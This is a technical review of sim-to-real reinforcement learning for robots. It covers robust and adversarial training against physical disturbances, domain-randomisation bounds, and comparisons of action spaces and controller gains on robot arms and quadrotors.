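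The same assumption removes any benefit from memory. Nature can in effect change the dynamics at every step, so earlier observations don't help the agent predict what comes next, and a policy that uses only the current state can be optimal. Kim and Sreenath note that domain randomisation gives nature less freedom because it fixes the dynamics for a whole episode. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) notes that the best policy for general uncertainty sets may need to use its history.

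### An opponent that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used a second neural network, the adversary, as the opponent. They reasoned, as Cha and colleagues later did with their random torques, that an error in the simulator has the same effect as an extra force. The adversary observes the robot's state and pushes on chosen parts of its body. Its reward is the negative of the robot's, so it learns which pushes do the most harm.

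The policy and adversary networks take turns training, each against a fixed version of the other. An adversary that never changed would be easier to implement, but the policy might learn to resist only its particular pushes. The limit on the adversary's force determines how much the policy must withstand. If the limit is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the adversary can prevent the robot from ever succeeding.

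The adversaries learned sensible tactics. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the adversary pushed to increase the tilt when the cart stood still and the pole was tilting. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with each method on each of five simulated tasks. The table gives the score of the best policy, tested without any disturbance.

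| Task | Ordinary training | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 5418 | 5854 |

Adversarial training raised the best score by 7 to 8% for the runner and the walker, and lowered it by about 1% for the swimmer and the hopper. Its average score over all 50 policies was higher on all four of these tasks, so part of its benefit was that fewer training runs went badly.

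The researchers also changed the robot's mass or the friction after training and tested the policies without retraining them. The ordinary policies lost much of their score when the friction changed, while the adversarially trained ones kept more of theirs. However, the ordinary policies had trained without any disturbances, so the tests don't show whether a learned adversary works better than random pushes or randomised masses. Kim and Sreenath later made that comparison.

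### An opponent that alters the commands

An adversary can also interfere with the actions themselves. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two models of this, each with a strength α between 0 and 1:

- In the probabilistic model, the robot carries out the policy's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action with probability α.
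- In the noisy model, the robot always carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the policy's action and ā is the adversary's.

Suppose α is 0.1, the policy's command is 1 and the adversary's is −1. Under the probabilistic model, the robot executes 1 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the rest. Under the noisy model, it executes 0.8 on every step. The average command is 0.8 in both cases, but the probabilistic disturbance resembles a sudden shove and the noisy one a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. The loaded joint that stopped 5 cm short is closer to the noisy model, because the load took the same amount off every command.

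With this approach, the designer doesn't have to list the masses and friction coefficients that might change, since α implicitly defines the uncertainty set. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic model is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set, and that its best policy need not randomise. Under the noisy model, the best policy may have to randomise because an adversary can exploit a predictable one. Their convergence proof covers exact calculations for the probabilistic model, and they describe the neural network version as a heuristic.

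They tuned this version on the simulated hopper, training five policies for each combination of settings. Each policy then ran for 100 episodes without an adversary, at masses not used in training. The probabilistic model worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, but the noisy model's results showed no clear pattern. The researchers then set α to 0.1 for both models and tested them on other simulated robots without further tuning. On most of these robots, both models beat ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot. These results are fairer evidence than those from the hopper, because the hopper's mass tests had guided the choice of settings.

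The exception was the pole-on-cart task, where training with the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training, either because the settings did not suit the task or because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task.

In another experiment, the policy gathered experience without disturbances, but the learning rule still assumed an adversary. The noisy model kept nearly all of its advantage, which therefore came mainly from the learning rule. The probabilistic model also needed the actual disturbances. Giving the adversary more training updates than the policy made the results worse, although in theory the order of optimisation should not matter for the probabilistic model.

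Researchers have since applied worst-case action noise to large robot models too. The method's main limitation is that the adversary can act only through the robot's motors, so it can't imitate a gust of wind against the robot's body.

### When a good average is enough

Under some conditions, training for the average also limits the loss in the worst case. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) represent the simulator as a set of M decision processes, one for each parameter setting and all equally likely in training. They measure the gap between the trained policy's return on the real robot and the return of the best possible policy for that robot. Over an episode of H steps, this gap can be at most H.

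The theory assumes that one of the M simulators matches the real robot exactly, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies, including those that use their whole history. It also assumes that in every simulator the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. A hand that can't pick up a cube it has dropped violates this last assumption, and without that assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H.

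Under these assumptions, for some constant c,

gap ≤ c · D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long at most doubles the total loss, so the loss per step falls by at least half. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows even more slowly, as a power of log H. Without that condition, the square root is unavoidable, because Chen and colleagues show that for any policy there is a set of M simulators in which it loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

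To prove this, suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M simulators. Its average loss is then at most C. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its losses add up to at most M × C. Since losses can't be negative, it can't lose more than that total in any one simulator. In the friction example, B is never more than 25 points behind the better policy for a given floor. A has the higher average, so it can't be more than 75 points behind on any floor. On the low-friction floor, it is 35 points behind.

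The remaining step is to find a policy with a small C. If the simulators differ clearly, a policy with memory can try actions that have different results in different simulators, rule out the simulators that don't fit, and then act optimally for the one that is left. A small example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this. In its simplest version, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth nothing, and the agent then returns to the start. Suppose two simulators differ only in which action is the good one. Over 100 rounds, a policy without memory misses about 50 rewards if it chooses at random, and either none or all 100 if it always takes the same action, depending on the simulator. A policy with memory can learn which action is good from the first round, so it misses at most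 one reward.

A similar result holds in control theory. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no single linear controller can stabilise from the current state alone, but that a controller using recent history can. The theory also fits the simulations of OpenAI's robot hand, in which the memoryless policy performed about as well as the LSTM when the physics was fixed but fell behind when it varied.

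The bound shows how the loss grows but is far too loose to predict a robot's performance. With c = 1, D = 10 and M = 100, it falls below the obvious limit of H only after about 2.6 billion steps, or more than three years at 25 actions a second.

Simulators usually draw their parameters from continuous ranges, so they almost never match the real robot exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's return changes gradually for dynamics close to the real ones. The main term of their new bound is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator near the real robot. Doubling the range of one parameter can halve this probability, and doubling ten ranges can divide it by 1,024. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) concludes that the designer needs strong prior knowledge to choose the distribution. Worst-case training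 does not depend on a distribution. The puck-pushing policy nevertheless transferred well with 95 randomised parameters. The bound is probably too pessimistic there because many combinations of parameters affected the puck in nearly the same way.

### Shifting training towards the hard cases

Uniform sampling spends as much training on easy settings as on hard ones. Kim and Sreenath's method, robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), instead concentrates on simulators in which the policy currently does badly. If the simulators start with equal weights and h_k is the policy's estimated value in simulator k, the new weight is

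w_k = exp(−β h_k) / Σ_j exp(−β h_j)

At β = 0, all simulators have equal weight, and as β grows, the worst one dominates. The algorithm sets β by limiting how far the weights may move from their starting values.

With policy A's success rates as the values and β = 2, the weights are 16% for the high-friction floor, 18% for the medium-friction floor and 66% for the low-friction floor. The weighted average success rate is 53% for A and 68% for B, so training now favours B. If the policy improves on the low-friction floor, the weights even out again.

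RAPO also applies exponential weighting within an episode, giving more weight to next states with low values. If the set P(s, a) contains all distributions close enough to the simulator's, the right weighting strength yields the minimum in the robust Bellman equation. A small network estimates that strength because calculating it exactly at every step would take too long.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on the simulated two-legged walker, scaling its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the default. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. Within that range, RAPO scored about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, and outside it, its score fell less than those of the other methods. Removing either kind of weighting made the policy less robust.

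In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to guide a load on a flexible cable along a path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random disturbances up to twice as strong as in training. EPOpt, listed in the table, is an earlier method that trains on the worst-performing fraction of simulated runs.

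| Method | Error inside the range | Error outside | Crashes outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Adversary of Pinto and colleagues | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Training with the learned adversary gave better results outside the training range than ordinary training. However, its errors were slightly larger than those of domain randomisation, and it crashed about twice as often. Adversarial training and EPOpt also lost some accuracy inside the training range, but RAPO largely avoided this loss.

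The errors cover only flights that did not crash. This probably makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate than they are, so RAPO's lead in accuracy may be larger than it looks. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. A policy with no crashes in 20 flights could also still have a true crash rate of up to about 14%. The table leaves out policies that infer their dynamics in flight, as the RAPTOR quadrotor policy did.

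### When the real system is outside the set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the dynamics in U. Policy B succeeds at least 65% of the time on the three floors, but on a slightly more slippery floor it might succeed 64% of the time or never. Extending the guarantee beyond U requires an assumption about how quickly performance changes with the dynamics, like the one Chen and colleagues make for dynamics close to the real robot's. Such an assumption is hard to justify for a walking robot because its foot contacts can magnify small errors.

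It can also be hard to tell what the set contains. Kim and Sreenath's formal set includes every transition rule close to the simulator's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the real robot can reach a state to which the simulator gives zero probability. If the simulator has no randomness, even a slightly heavier robot causes this, because each of its steps ends in a slightly different place. Such a robot is outside the formal set however large the designer makes it. Mixing several simulators adds possible next states, but the real robot's next state may still match none of them.

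A designer can enlarge the set to be safer, but the policy then gives up more performance elsewhere, as with the walking policies that became slower under randomisation. Training against a set that includes something like the icy floor guarantees nothing.

Policies can still do well outside the set they trained on. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push only on the feet of the hopper and the walker, yet the policies also coped better with a heavier or lighter torso. The RAPO quadrotor also carried twice the maximum training load on a cable twice as long. No theorem covers either result, so an engineer who expects an even heavier load would have to test the policy with that load.

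## One robot arm controlled through thirteen action spaces

The training methods described so far vary the physics but not the meaning of the policy's commands, which a designer must also choose. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) compared 13 action spaces on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. They trained new policies for each action space, so this is a retraining test. It shows which action spaces produce policies that transfer well from simulation to the real arm, but not how well a trained policy would perform if its action space changed.

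### Thirteen kinds of command

With joint torque commands, the policy outputs the torque directly. The other 12 action spaces all end in the same kind of position controller that the loaded joint had, which takes a target angle and a target velocity. In the joint position space, the policy sets the target angle, and software calculates the target velocity from how that angle changes. In the joint velocity space, the policy sets the target velocity, and software adds it up over time to get the target angle.

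Cartesian commands describe the end of the arm instead of its joints. The policy sets either a pose (position and orientation) or a velocity, and software uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint velocities that would move the end of the arm as requested.

Each of these four spaces also has two delta versions, in which the action a changes the target instead of setting it outright:

one-step delta: target = measured value + c · a · dt

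multi-step delta: target = previous target + c · a · dt

Here dt is the length of a step, and the constant c limits the change. Suppose a joint with a stiffness of 100 N/m has to push a box that resists with 5 N, and the target can move 1 cm per step. If we ignore damping, a one-step target is never more than 1 cm ahead of the joint, so the joint pushes with at most 1 N and the box doesn't move. A multi-step target can keep advancing until it is 5 cm ahead and the joint pushes with 5 N. It can also get far ahead of a joint that can't keep up.

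The arm had to reach a random point with its end in one task and push a wooden box across a table to a goal in the other. To find good settings, Aljalbout and colleagues first trained over 20,000 agents in simulation and tested over 1,500 on the real arm. They then trained five policies for each action space and task, and ran the best three on the real arm. The whole study covers more than 250 trained agents, not counting those used to find the settings. They randomised the box's mass and friction, but list no randomisation of the arm's dynamics.

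### Similar in simulation, different on the real arm

The table gives average success rates, along with two measures from the reaching task that are explained below.

| Command | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Constraint violations | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 100% | 6% | 87% | 4% | 100% | 0.22 rad |
| – one-step delta | 100% | 86% | 99% | 48% | 14% | 0.45 rad |
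| – multi-step delta | 100% | 69% | 90% | 36% | 0% | 0.03 rad |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 0% | 0.03 rad |
| – one-step delta | 100% | 97% | 99% | 88% | 13% | 0.18 rad |
| – multi-step delta | 100% | 93% | 100% | 96% | 37% | 0.03 rad |
| Joint torque | 100% | 64% | 40% | not run | 22% | 0.52 rad |
| Cartesian position | 99% | 25% | 100% | 57% | 26% | 0.16 rad |
| – one-step delta | 89% | 44% | 99% | 55% | 21% | 0.27 rad |
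| – multi-step delta | 100% | 68% | 100% | 73% | 13% | 0.28 rad |
| Cartesian velocity | 100% | 43% | 99% | 73% | 12% | 0.35 rad |
| – one-step delta | 97% | 24% | 99% | 61% | 17% | 0.40 rad |
| – multi-step delta | 99% | 58% | 86% | 74% | 4% | 0.13 rad |

Twelve of the 13 action spaces scored at least 97% in simulated reaching, but their real success rates ranged from 6% to 100%. A developer would have had almost no basis for choosing among them from the simulated results alone.

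Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that transfer is helped by a small tracking error and by commands that control a higher derivative (velocity instead of position), although torque is an exception to the latter.

Joint velocity commands beat joint position commands in all six comparisons. The advantage of velocity was much weaker among Cartesian commands. Cartesian velocity did better than Cartesian position in pushing, by 1 to 16 points, but in reaching, both delta versions of Cartesian velocity did worse than their position counterparts.

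Moving a target joint angle by a set amount at each step is nearly the same as requesting a speed, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out. But one-step joint position deltas succeeded in 48% of real pushing trials, while plain joint velocity succeeded in 90%. The choice between position and velocity control can't explain that gap alone, so details such as the scaling and clipping of the targets may also matter.

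### Does tracking error explain the gap?

The normalised tracking error is the distance between a target and the value the arm has reached one step later, divided by the variable's full range. If a joint with a range of 4 radians receives a target 1 radian away and moves 0.2 radians towards it in one step, the error is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2.

Tracking error arguably matters because the simulated and real arms have little room to differ when they can reach a target in a single step. A distant target acts more like a force command, and the resulting movement depends on friction, inertia and everything else that the simulator models slightly inaccurately. Among the joint position spaces, those with smaller tracking errors transferred better.

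One-step deltas start from the arm's measured state, so they have lower tracking error than multi-step deltas. If tracking error were decisive, they should also transfer better. They did so in only three of the eight comparisons, all with joint commands. With Cartesian commands, multi-step deltas always transferred better. Inverse kinematics adds its own errors with Cartesian commands, so these results limit the tracking-error explanation without refuting it.

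Tracking errors in position and velocity spaces are also hard to compare, since position error is a fraction of a joint's range and velocity error is a fraction of its top speed. And on the four-legged Laikago, the policies that transferred had soft joints that lagged well behind their targets.

### A filter that the simulator did not have

The constraint violations in the table are the share of steps at which a policy's command would break at least one of the arm's motion limits, such as those on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Plain joint position commands broke a limit at every step.

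On the real arm, all commands except torques passed through a low-pass filter, which smooths out changes faster than about 5 cycles a second, and a rate limiter, which keeps commands within the motion limits. The simulator had neither. If the filter is the simplest kind, only about 41% of a sudden change in the target gets through within one policy step, a sixtieth of a second. The joint position policies were not trained with this delay or these limits, and their 6% may reflect that more than any error in the simulated physics. Aljalbout and colleagues accept that violating the motion limits widens the gap by triggering the safety mechanisms.

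Adding the rate limiter to the simulator made learning much worse. The researchers attribute this to the loss of the Markov property, which occurs because the limiter's output depends on earlier commands as well as the current state. The policy's observations did not include its previous command, and adding it might have helped.

The filter and limiter can't explain all the failures. Multi-step joint position commands almost never broke a limit, yet succeeded in only 69% of real reaching trials and 36% of pushing trials. In pushing, joint velocity commands broke a limit at 66% of steps but succeeded 90% of the time. Smoothing may affect velocity commands less. A smoothed burst of velocity is delayed but eventually moves the joint just as far, whereas a position target that changes before the filtered command reaches it never takes full effect.

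*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) similarly argues that a policy learns in a loop with its controller, so the two can't be treated independently. Each of the 13 success rates therefore measures a combination of command, controller and safety layer as a whole.

### Why a low replay error is not enough

The last column of the table shows the offline replay error, measured as the average difference in joint angles. Aljalbout and colleagues call it offline trajectory error. It predicted transfer poorly in this study. The multi-step joint position delta had an error of 0.03 radians and a 69% success rate in reaching on the real robot, but the one-step version had an error of 0.45 radians and an 86% success rate. Across all 13 action spaces, the correlation between replay error and real-robot success was only about −0.3.

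The two delta rules explain much of the difference in replay error. Suppose every action commands a 1-degree increase, and that in each step the real joint covers 80% of the distance to its target and the simulated joint 90%. Under the one-step rule, each new target is set from the joint's current position, so after 50 steps the real joint has turned 40 degrees and the simulated one 45. Under the multi-step rule, the replayed actions add up to the same target for both joints, which end up only about 0.14 degrees apart. A one-step policy running with feedback would keep moving the joint until it had closed the 5-degree gap.

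### Quadrotors favour a level in between

*A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) reports a similar retraining test on quadrotors with three kinds of command. The policy could set each rotor's thrust, the total thrust together with the body's turning rate, or the quadrotor's velocity. The table shows the average distance from a racing path.

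| Command | Simulator used in training | More accurate simulator, 20 ms delay | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust of each rotor | 9 cm | crash | not flown |
| Total thrust and turning rates | 12 cm | 15 cm | 53 cm |
| Velocity | 198 cm | 177 cm | 201 cm |

Velocity commands did worst on this task, because they don't reflect which accelerations a quadrotor can produce. Rotor thrusts did best on the fastest path in the original simulator, but at least one of the ten policies crashed on each of the four racing paths in the more accurate simulator. Unlike the policies in the first column, those in the middle column had trained with randomised dynamics, so the two columns differ in more than the simulator.

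Kaufmann and colleagues judged the rotor-thrust policies too sensitive to delay to fly on the real quadrotor, which had a communication delay of 60 ms. When a policy commands turning rates, an onboard controller stabilises the quadrotor using onboard motion sensors, whereas with rotor-thrust commands all stabilisation goes through the delayed link. Training varied mass, inertia, drag and gravity, but the list of randomised parameters doesn't include delay. The results therefore show that rotor-thrust policies perform poorly under a delay they were not trained on, but not that rotor-thrust commands transfer poorly in general.

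Later work supports this narrower reading. The RAPTOR policy commanded the motors of ten real quadrotors directly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that sends motor commands 500 times a second from the quadrotor's own flight computer, so no radio link delays them. The team varied most physical parameters by 40 to 50% when training most of its networks. Its quadrotor won a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions and reaching 100 km/h. The team did not train a version with turning-rate commands, so the race shows that motor commands can work at the limit of performance, but not that they work better. Swift, an earlier system that commanded thrust and turning rates, had already beaten champion pilots.

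Higher-level commands still seem to work well for less extreme flying. *AirGym* (2025) compares five levels of command and reports that training slows as the policy has to replace more controller layers. With either velocity or turning-rate commands, navigation success approached 80%.

### The case for and against direct torque

The arm and the quadrotors raise the same question, which is how much of the control to leave to a hand-written controller.

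The argument against direct torque control is that nothing outside the policy corrects errors. In the 13-space study, a torque command stayed fixed for a sixtieth of a second whatever the arm did, while on the real arm the other commands went to a controller that ran 1,000 times a second. Torque commands also had the highest replay error. Policies learned the reaching task fastest with torque commands, but averaged 40% success in simulated pushing, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Two policies that always succeed and three that always fail would give these figures. Longer training solved the pushing task but took a lot of computation.

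Aljalbout and colleagues never ran these pushing policies on the real arm. All of them moved too jerkily or aggressively to be safe with the arm so close to a rigid table, and neither extra penalties nor more frequent commands fixed this.

A good controller can also compensate for errors in the simulator. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two controllers beneath the policy, a simple proportional one and a more sophisticated one, and concludes that the more sophisticated one made up for part of the error.

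However, the designer has to tune the controller and reproduce it in simulation, which is easy to get wrong, as the missing filter and rate limiter show. *SkyDreamer* (2025) argues that for quadrotors, a motor's response is generally easier to model than the behaviour of the controller above it. Direct torque also avoids the restrictions that a controller places on what the policy can do.

In *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation*, Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulator to transfer a torque-control policy to a real Franka arm. They measured each joint's static friction by raising the torque until the joint moved. They then adjusted the simulated friction and inertia until simulated movements matched recorded ones, and set corrections for gravity by hand. They varied friction by 10% and inertia by 5% during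 training, because wider ranges made training unstable. The resulting policy reached four random goals on the real arm, with slight deviations at two of them. This is encouraging, but they give no success rate and the arm touched nothing, so the difficulty that stopped the pushing experiments remains.

Torque control may suit walking robots better than arms. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which torque policies for two-legged robots transferred better than position policies but needed more training data. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues abandoned torque for their own arm because it was harder to train and unstable in simulation.

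### Newer evidence on velocity commands

Azimi and colleagues also provide the closest check on the 13-space study. They compared four action spaces for picking up and pushing a block, using the same model of arm but giving the policy camera images. In simulation, all four spaces succeeded at picking at least 98% of the time. On the real arm, they ran 12 picking trials and 10 pushing trials per space.

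| Command | Picking, real success | Pushing, median distance | Pushing, median collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 41 cm | 8 |
| Joint position increment | 100% | 10 cm | 0 |
| Cartesian pose increment | 42% | 5 cm | 0 |
| Cartesian velocity | 0% | 0 cm | 2.5 |

Joint velocity again performed best, although position increments picked up the block faster (2.1 seconds against 3.6) after the researchers had carefully tuned the controller's stiffness and damping. In pushing, the velocity policy moved the block furthest but often hit it hard.

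The joint velocity policy also passed an unplanned fixed-policy test when the researchers, for safety, cut its picking commands on the real arm to a fifth of their size in simulation. It still succeeded in all 12 trials. Scaling joint velocities changes the arm's speed but not its direction, so the policy can keep going until the arm arrives, whereas scaling absolute joint positions would send the arm to the wrong place. This tolerance was not enough for the Cartesian velocity policy, which failed every trial after the same reduction.

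Azimi and colleagues suspect that inverse kinematics caused the Cartesian failures. Any error in the assumed lengths of the arm's links carries through inverse kinematics into the joint commands, and some poses can require abrupt joint movements. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* supports this suspicion. Its policy also commands the pose of the end of the arm, but the controller computes torques directly from the error in that pose. Switching to position control of the joints, with or without inverse kinematics, made both training and the final policy substantially worse. The poor Cartesian results in the other two studies may therefore come from the conversion to joint movements rather than from Cartesian commands themselves.

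In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots with policies trained by behaviour cloning. They always used a position controller, so they did not test velocity control. Predicting changes in position instead of absolute positions raised average scores by 8 to 15 points. Joint commands usually did better than Cartesian ones on a single robot with plenty of data, but Cartesian commands did better when the policy had to transfer between robots.

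In the 13-space study, switching from absolute joint positions to one-step deltas raised reaching success on the real arm by 80 points. The gain is probably smaller here because demonstrations record movements a real arm has made, so the copied targets stay within its abilities. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator without motion limits can learn targets the arm can't follow. If so, transfer fails because the policy has learned to make its targets jump, rather than because it commands absolute positions.

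Performance also depends on the point from which a change in position is measured. Feng and colleagues' policies predict up to two seconds of movement at once. They worked better when every change was measured from the robot's state at the start of that period rather than from the previous predicted position, because measuring from the previous position lets errors add up. With that method, Feng and colleagues' worst-case bound allows the total error to grow almost 40-fold over 60 steps.

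### Giving a trained policy new actions

All these studies train a separate policy for each action space. Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues (2020), in *From Video Game to Real Robot*, instead took a trained policy and changed its actions. They trained a network in the video game Doom to walk to a red pillar using four actions: forward, backward, turn left and turn right. They then replaced its output layer so that it could choose from 24 combinations of speed and turning.

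Retraining only the output layer, with the rest of the network frozen, raised the success rate in simulation to at least 99% for all three starting networks, in about half the steps of training from scratch. Retraining the whole network was less reliable, with success rates of 59%, 100% and 54%. On a wheeled robot, retraining the output layer took four to five hours per run, and the two runs reached success rates of 80% and 100%. Most of what the network had learned therefore carried over to the new actions, although the policy could not run without new training.

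In another simulated test, the researchers removed actions from the original four. The network relearned the task without one of its turns or without the backward action. It failed without the forward action, because it would have had to reverse towards a pillar it could no longer see, and it had no memory of where the pillar was.

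## Changing the stiffness and damping of the controller

The 13-space study varied the kind of command but not the gains of the position controller. Bronars and colleagues kept position commands and varied the gains to find which make a policy easiest to learn and to transfer. They retrained the policy for each setting, so their results don't show what happens when someone retunes the controller of an already trained policy.

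They used a grid of 49 combinations of stiffness Kp and damping Kd, each spanning more than two orders of magnitude. What counts as heavy damping depends on the stiffness and on the mass m that the joint moves. The damping ratio combines all three:

ζ = Kd / (2 √(m · Kp))

When the damping ratio is below 1, the joint is underdamped, so it overshoots its target and swings back. Above 1, it is overdamped and moves slowly towards the target without overshooting. For a sliding joint that moves a 1 kg mass, the ratio equals 1 at a damping of 20 N·s/m when the stiffness is 100 N/m, and at about 45 N·s/m when the stiffness is 500 N/m.

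### A stiff arm with a soft controller

A policy that reacts to the joint's position can change how stiff the joint seems from outside. Suppose something pushes the joint a distance x from its goal, and the policy responds by moving the target a distance kx in the opposite direction. The spring now stretches by (1 + k)x, so the joint resists as if its stiffness were

K_effective = Kp · (1 + k)

With k = 4, a 100 N/m controller resists like a 500 N/m one. With k = −0.8, the target follows the joint as the joint yields, so a 500 N/m controller resists like a 100 N/m one.

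Bronars and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce both effects in a simulated arm. They paired a soft controller with a reward that dropped sharply as the arm left its pose, and pushed the arm at random during training. They paired a stiff controller with a more forgiving reward and a penalty for changing the command abruptly. They then measured the arm's stiffness under each policy by applying a force to its end and dividing the force by the distance the arm had moved once it settled. The arm was about five times as stiff with the soft controller as with the stiff one, although the soft controller was 32 times softer. The policies therefore changed the ratio between the two stiffnesses by a factor of about 160.

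This measurement describes the arm after the policy has had time to respond. A policy that acts 50 times a second, as most of theirs did, can take up to 20 milliseconds to react to a sudden collision, so the arm's first response still depends on the controller's gains.

### The same motion under different gains

The effect of gains on behaviour cloning is hard to isolate. If people record new demonstrations at each setting, the movements change as well as the commands, because a person steers a sluggish arm differently from a responsive one. A policy might then do better just because its demonstrations were better.

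To avoid this, Bronars and colleagues computed different commands for the same movement, a method they call torque-to-position retargeting. At each moment, the controller applies the torque

τ = Kp (q_des − q) − Kd q̇

where q_des is the commanded position. This version of the controller damps all motion, with no target velocity. If a recording contains the torque τ, the position q and the velocity q̇, the only unknown is the command. Adding Kd q̇ to both sides and dividing by Kp gives

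q_des = q + (τ + Kd q̇) / Kp

The earlier formula for a joint at rest is the case where q̇ = 0. For a sliding joint that moves at 0.1 m/s and pushes with 5 N, the commands would be as follows.

| Stiffness | Damping | Distance of the target ahead of the joint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N/m | 20 N·s/m | 7 cm |
| 100 N/m | 200 N·s/m | 25 cm |
| 500 N/m | 20 N·s/m | 1.4 cm |
| 500 N/m | 200 N·s/m | 5 cm |

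All four commands produce the same force at that moment, and so the same motion. The researchers applied this to whole demonstrations in simulation:

1. They recorded each demonstration 500 times a second as torques, which don't depend on any gains.
2. They converted the torques into position commands for every gain setting.
3. They replayed the commands 50 times a second, holding each for 20 milliseconds, and kept only the replays that completed the task.
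4. They trained a separate policy on the data for each setting.

The formula is exact only at the instant of recording, because the joint keeps moving while the command stays fixed. To test how much this matters, the researchers replayed a block-stacking movement at the four corners of the grid. At 20 or more commands a second, at least 90% of the replays succeeded and the mean squared error in joint position stayed below 0.001, which for angles in radians is a typical error of under 2 degrees. At slower rates, the replays did worse in the parts of the task that involved contact. The check covered only one task, but it supports the claim that the datasets contained nearly the same movements. If so, differences between the resulting policies come mainly from the commands they had to learn and from how the controller handled their mistakes.

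### Why cloning worked best with soft, heavily damped gains

The researchers cloned policies for six simulated tasks and ran 100 trials for each task and gain setting. The table compares the soft, heavily damped part of the grid with all other settings combined.

| Task | Soft and heavily damped | All other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 85.1% | 39.0% |
| Opening a dishwasher | 70.1% | 45.6% |
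| Hanging a mug | 62.4% | 40.9% |
| Handing over an object between two arms | 35.1% | 16.5% |
| Loading a dish rack | 28.2% | 14.8% |
| Unloading a dish rack | 12.7% | 6.9% |

Policies did better with soft, heavily damped gains on every task. Across all six, each doubling of the stiffness lowered the odds of success by about 15%, and each doubling of the damping raised them by about 25%. The agreement between the six tasks is more convincing than the paper's extremely small p-values, which treat every trial as independent even though randomness in a policy's training run affects all of its trials. On block stacking, soft, heavily damped gains also remained better after changes to the network, the amount of data, the number of actions predicted at once and the command rate.

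The better policies reproduced the recorded commands in held-out demonstrations less accurately than policies trained with stiff gains did. This is partly because soft, heavily damped gains lead to larger commands, which leave room for larger errors. In the example above, these gains put the target 25 cm ahead of the joint.

What matters for the task, however, is how far a wrong command moves the arm. A command error δa adds a force of Kp · δa, so a soft controller turns the same mistake into a smaller push. Damping then drains away the resulting motion. Bronars and colleagues prove that if the errors are random and independent from moment to moment, with strength σ², the position error settles at a variance of

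Var(δq) = σ² · Kp / (2 Kd)

The variance does not depend on the mass. At a damping of 20 N·s/m, raising the stiffness from 100 to 500 N/m multiplies the variance by five and the typical error by about 2.2. A policy for the softer controller could therefore make command errors up to about 2.2 times as large and still keep the arm equally close to its path.

To check this, the researchers replayed recorded commands without a policy and added random noise about as large as the policies' errors. Most replays with soft gains still succeeded, while those with stiff gains failed completely.

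The theorem depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a policy always commands a position 1 cm too far to the left, the joint eventually settles 1 cm too far to the left whatever its gains. Soft, heavily damped gains average out fluctuating errors but only delay the effect of a constant one. Real policies probably make both kinds of error. The results on the six tasks suggest that in practice the averaging outweighed the larger command errors.

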